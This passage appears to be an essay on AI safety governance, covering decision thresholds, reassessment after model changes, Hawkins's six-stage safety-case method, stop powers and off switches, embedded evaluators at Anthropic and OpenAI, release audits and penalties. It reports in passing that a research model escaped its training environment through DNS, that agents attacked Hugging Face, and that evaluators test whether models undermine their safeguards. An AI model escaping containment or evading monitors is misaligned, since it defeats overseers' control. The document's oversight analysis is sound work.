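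METR later made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the answer was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Consider two rules a company might apply to that result:

- Act if the best estimate is above 2. The company does nothing.
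- Act unless the evidence rules out 2. The company acts.

Both rules have "a threshold of 2", and a company that chooses between them after seeing the estimate can choose its answer. (Anthropic's threshold also depends on whether AI caused the increase. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.)

The cautious rule will sometimes delay a harmless model. A fixed threshold can also be arbitrary when nobody has measured an ability before, and developers can train a model to score just under it. These are good reasons to let a company depart from its rule, provided that it publishes the departure and names the person who approved it, but they are weaker reasons to have no rule.

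### Reassessing after a change

A safety result applies to one model with particular safeguards in a particular use, and any of these can change. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the safeguards OpenAI used in its products for customers. Boeing never updated its formal assessment of MCAS to fully reflect the 2016 redesign.

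When OpenAI accepts a risk under its legal framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. This could make later reassessment much easier. For example, if an insulin pump is safe only because its reservoir is small, recording that fact would warn an engineer who wants to fit a bigger one.

OpenAI also reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It relies mainly on isolated environments during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and on protections against misuse after release. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes one of these reviews in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before OpenAI could deploy it more widely to staff. A review at that point can still lead to more training,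 which is harder to arrange once customers have a release date. But a model can also change within a stage, for example when researchers give it a new tool.

Developers can't repeat weeks of testing after every small update, so they need a quick check to identify the significant ones. The way a company measures significance can let it avoid reassessment, even unintentionally. Suppose a rule requires reassessment after a 10% gain, and each of ten updates improves a model's score by 3%, for a total gain of 34%. Comparing each version with the one before would never trigger the rule, but comparing it with the last fully assessed version would trigger it at the fourth update.

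Reassessment can also discourage repairs. The rail project that Weits and Stanghellini describe left a known error in place partly because any significant change meant repeating the approval. A company could let engineers add a protection at once and assess it afterwards, but it would have to accept that the protection might occasionally cause a new problem.

### Hawkins's six stages

Rules about timing don't make anyone look hard for flaws. Hawkins designed his method for writing safety cases to do that while the design is still open. It has six stages:

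1. The developers write one level of the argument, such as the claim that the pump is safe because they have dealt with each known hazard.
2. They look for challenges to it. A challenge may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it.
3. They choose a response to each challenge. They can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons to trust the evidence, set rules for how people use the system, or monitor for the problem.
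4. They carry out these responses, then go back to the first stage and write the next level of detail.
5. People who did not write the safety case review it, possibly several times during development.
6. The company watches for new evidence and for changes to the system, and updates the safety case. It may have to restrict or stop the system in the meantime.

In the insulin pump example, the developers ask whether the factory builds the pump the design document describes, whether a user could modify it, and whether people will use it as the guide instructs. They dismiss the challenge about modification because tests show that nobody can tamper with the pump. The challenge about use leads to requirements for training and for checks on how people use the pump. The developers keep a record of the challenges they dismiss so that a later reader can disagree.

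The return from the fourth stage to the first matters most. Hawkins writes that companies generally leave challenges to a reviewer who sees the finished safety case, so until then the developers have little reason to doubt their own design. Under his method, developers have to question each level of the design before building on it.

An AI developer might start with the claim that a model can't reach the internet during training. Someone would then ask whether the model could get out through each remaining connection, including DNS, the internet's address system. A research model at OpenAI escaped through DNS in September. OpenAI had its strongest models search for ways out of its training environment, a good example of this second stage, but only after the escape.

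Nobody has yet shown that the method works better than ordinary practice. Hawkins demonstrates it on a simplified pump and leaves larger examples, and trials by independent developers, to future work. Developers also choose their own challenges, so they may choose ones they can easily answer. The independent review in the fifth stage can correct this only if the reviewers know enough to think of harder challenges.

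OpenAI's plan for safety cases has a similar aim. Its September 2026 guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still turning the guidelines into a framework. If a training run can't continue without a document, the document comes early enough to affect the model. But if its writers only collect reasons to continue, it will have the same fault as the Nimrod's safety case.

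### Somebody who can stop the work

Naming one person to assess the risks makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked. Uber's self-driving division had no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. On the Nimrod, three organisations each relied on the others to find the danger.

Naming a safety officer does little by itself. English hospitals must appoint a clinical safety officer, but many of these officers fit the work around another job and can't stop a purchase. The nuclear regulator at Darlington had more influence because the station could not run without a licence from the regulator.

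OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and Anthropic's safety officer and chief executive jointly approve Risk Reports. At both companies, the final decision therefore involves people who are also responsible for commercial success.

The person in charge also needs a working off switch, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI's failed in September. By November, OpenAI could cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Software agents can do a lot in 35 seconds, so it helps that jobs also stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

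Stopping a training run over a false alarm leaves expensive computers idle. Suppose a stop costs $20 million and could prevent an accident that does $1 billion in damage. Stopping is worth the cost if the chance of preventing the accident is more than 2%. But the company pays the $20 million now, while other people might suffer most of the damage, so its managers may demand a much higher chance before stopping.

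OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can also lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org. The company wants shared thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. It has not said exactly where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

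A person with this power can also use it badly, as the admiral did when he rejected the warnings about the Navy's positioning system. It would be safer to let any of several people stop the work but require two to restart it, one of them from outside the project. A company that did this would have more false alarms, but it could recover from them, unlike some accidents.

### Reviewers inside the company

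Outside experts used to test many AI models shortly before release, when the company had little time to change them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss dangers that depend on a company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo Research tests AI models for a living and wanted embedded access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

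In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

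A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their respective agreements.

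| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
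| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

OpenAI gives outside evaluators less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said they would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but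 welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

Outside review has already changed some documents. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. In May 2026, METR published two versions of another review (METR, 2026), and the second took account of changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. A more accurate report could lead to better decisions later, but neither case shows a change to a model.

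Reviews like these take little staff time by the industry's standards. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving involved about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

The larger drawback for Anthropic was the risk of revealing secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it was not free to discuss. Readers can therefore see how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence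 contains.

A review is harder to trust when the reviewer depends on the company. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, though Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

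The ban on publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use is probably the most serious restriction. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's systems reached outside networks during cyber testing. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of OpenAI's board but not the public, so outsiders might never learn whether the committee acted on the warning.

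Access doesn't guarantee a good review either. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Research on workplace audits supports her view, finding that auditors with full access to a site still spent much of their time on documents and managers.

### Tracing releases back to the analysis

An auditor could also work backwards from each decision to release a model, finding the safety analysis, checking whether it came before the decision, and looking for anything that changed because of it. This is traceability applied to managers' choices instead of code. Hutchinson did something similar for workplace safety by examining what audits had asked companies to correct. The study of pollution planning laws was possible because factories had to report their pollution to a public inventory.

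Here is an invented example. An auditor examines 20 releases by one AI company and finds the following:

| Finding | Number of releases |
|---|---|
| Assessment dated before the release decision | 14 |
| Assessment dated later, or missing | 6 |
| Change to the model or its safeguards traced to the assessment | 5 |
| Release delayed because of the assessment | 2 |

In six of the 20 cases (30%), the written assessment came too late to inform the decision, although staff may have known the test results before anyone wrote them up. If all five changes and both delays were among the 14 cases with timely assessments, the analysis had a visible effect in five to seven of those cases (36% to 50%). The lower figure assumes that each delay gave engineers time to make one of the five changes, and the higher figure assumes that the delays and changes occurred in separate cases.

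If the delays and changes overlapped, the auditor can then read the other nine timely assessments more closely. In four, the analysts found no serious problem. In three, dated notes show that the team had removed the hazard before training began. In the last two, the analysts asked for a change and managers refused. The totals count all nine as "no change", although the three early fixes are the best result a safety team can hope for and the two refusals may be the worst.

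Making few changes after a final safety assessment can be a sign of good early design. If a company leaves dangerous material out of the training data from the start, the assessment may find nothing to correct. Another company could change 15 of its 20 releases after assessment because it designs carelessly and catches its mistakes late.

A company that wants a good score could also stage the evidence. It could leave a trivial flaw in a draft, pretend to discover it during the assessment and record the repair. It could announce an early release date that it never intended to meet, then call the later release a safety delay. Or it could hold the formal decision meeting after the assessment, even though managers had already agreed to go ahead.

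An auditor can make these tricks harder by asking when the flaw first appeared, whether earlier models already had the repair, and what date the company had given its own engineers. Regulators should also not set a target for the number of changes, since that would reward companies for creating flaws to fix.

The auditor doesn't have to examine every release. If six of the 20 assessments are late or missing, a random sample of five has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is late, the chance falls to 25%, so a small sample is better at detecting a habit than a single lapse. As at Darlington, the company must not know in advance which releases will be chosen.

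Such an audit should also cover the start of large training runs, wider use by staff, and models the company abandoned. Otherwise it would miss many of the early decisions that a safety analysis can most easily influence. The audit would mainly require keeping dated records and the time of an auditor who understands the models.

The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI cover particular models, tests and risks, and their published plans don't include tracing a series of releases in this way. Legislation may eventually make more auditors available. Lehane writes that OpenAI supports two California bills, one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by September 9, 2026, and were awaiting the governor's decision.

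### Penalties for silence, and protection for staff

All these measures depend on truthful records. Norwegian employees described companies that had shown auditors false contingency plans, and BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many of the Nimrod's hazards remained open. English hospitals lacked both required reports for most of their software, and nobody routinely enforced the law.

A penalty deters a company only if it is large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in turnover and a one-in-five chance of a regulator discovering a violation. The expected cost of a maximum fine would be $200,000 in California and $60 million under the EU's AI Act. If releasing a model a month early brings in $100 million, neither would outweigh the gain by itself, though lawsuits and lost customers could add to the cost.

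Penalties also have to cover missing statements. If the law punishes only false ones, the easiest way to comply is to publish less. Lehane supports a duty for companies to promptly tell other organisations when a company's model breaks into their systems and accesses protected data during testing. A developer might otherwise prefer to keep such an incident quiet.

Statements that are accurate but leave out doubts are harder to punish. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private report said that AI plausibly had. The public statement matched the company's best estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But readers would have learnt more if it had said the speedup was "slightly below two, and possibly above".

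Employees are often the first to know about such gaps. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law does not cover every employee who might see a problem, and legal protection may not persuade someone to speak up when their career depends on a few companies.

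The rules for outside assessors could also discourage staff. According to NPR, if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for the second rule, because an employee can be mistaken. The first is harder to defend, since the employees with the most to report may be the least willing to let the company know.

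### Will people write less honestly if a court may read it?

Fear of lawsuits could undo some of this, because a written doubt can become evidence, as the Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor did. Harsher penalties give people more reason to keep such doubts out of the file.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by basing penalties on a company's final claims and on missing documents, rather than on doubts recorded along the way. A court could treat a recorded doubt and a reasoned answer to it as evidence of care. A company that recorded a serious doubt and ignored it would rightly still be in trouble.

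Separate public and private versions of a report also help people write frankly. Anthropic's private report was more open about uncertainty than its public one, and METR could read both. But this works only while somebody outside the company compares the two and is free to say that they differ.

### Can the rules keep up?

AI developers also object that nobody yet knows the right thresholds. OpenAI's rules were out of date by August 2026, when it began rewriting them, and Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. A law that set a particular test score as a threshold in 2024 would probably be useless now, so Lehane asks for national rules that can change with the technology.

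This is a strong argument against fixing the thresholds for years, but a much weaker one against fixing them for the length of one decision. A developer could revise its thresholds as often as it liked, as long as a looser threshold applied only to models it had not yet begun to test. A stricter one could apply immediately, because researchers sometimes discover a new danger halfway through testing.

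Most of the other measures don't depend on settled science. A company that is unsure what the threshold should be can still record when it finished an assessment, give somebody the power to stop a run, and let an outsider publish a disagreement. These records are more useful when the tests are unreliable, because people can use them to re-examine an old decision once they understand the danger better.
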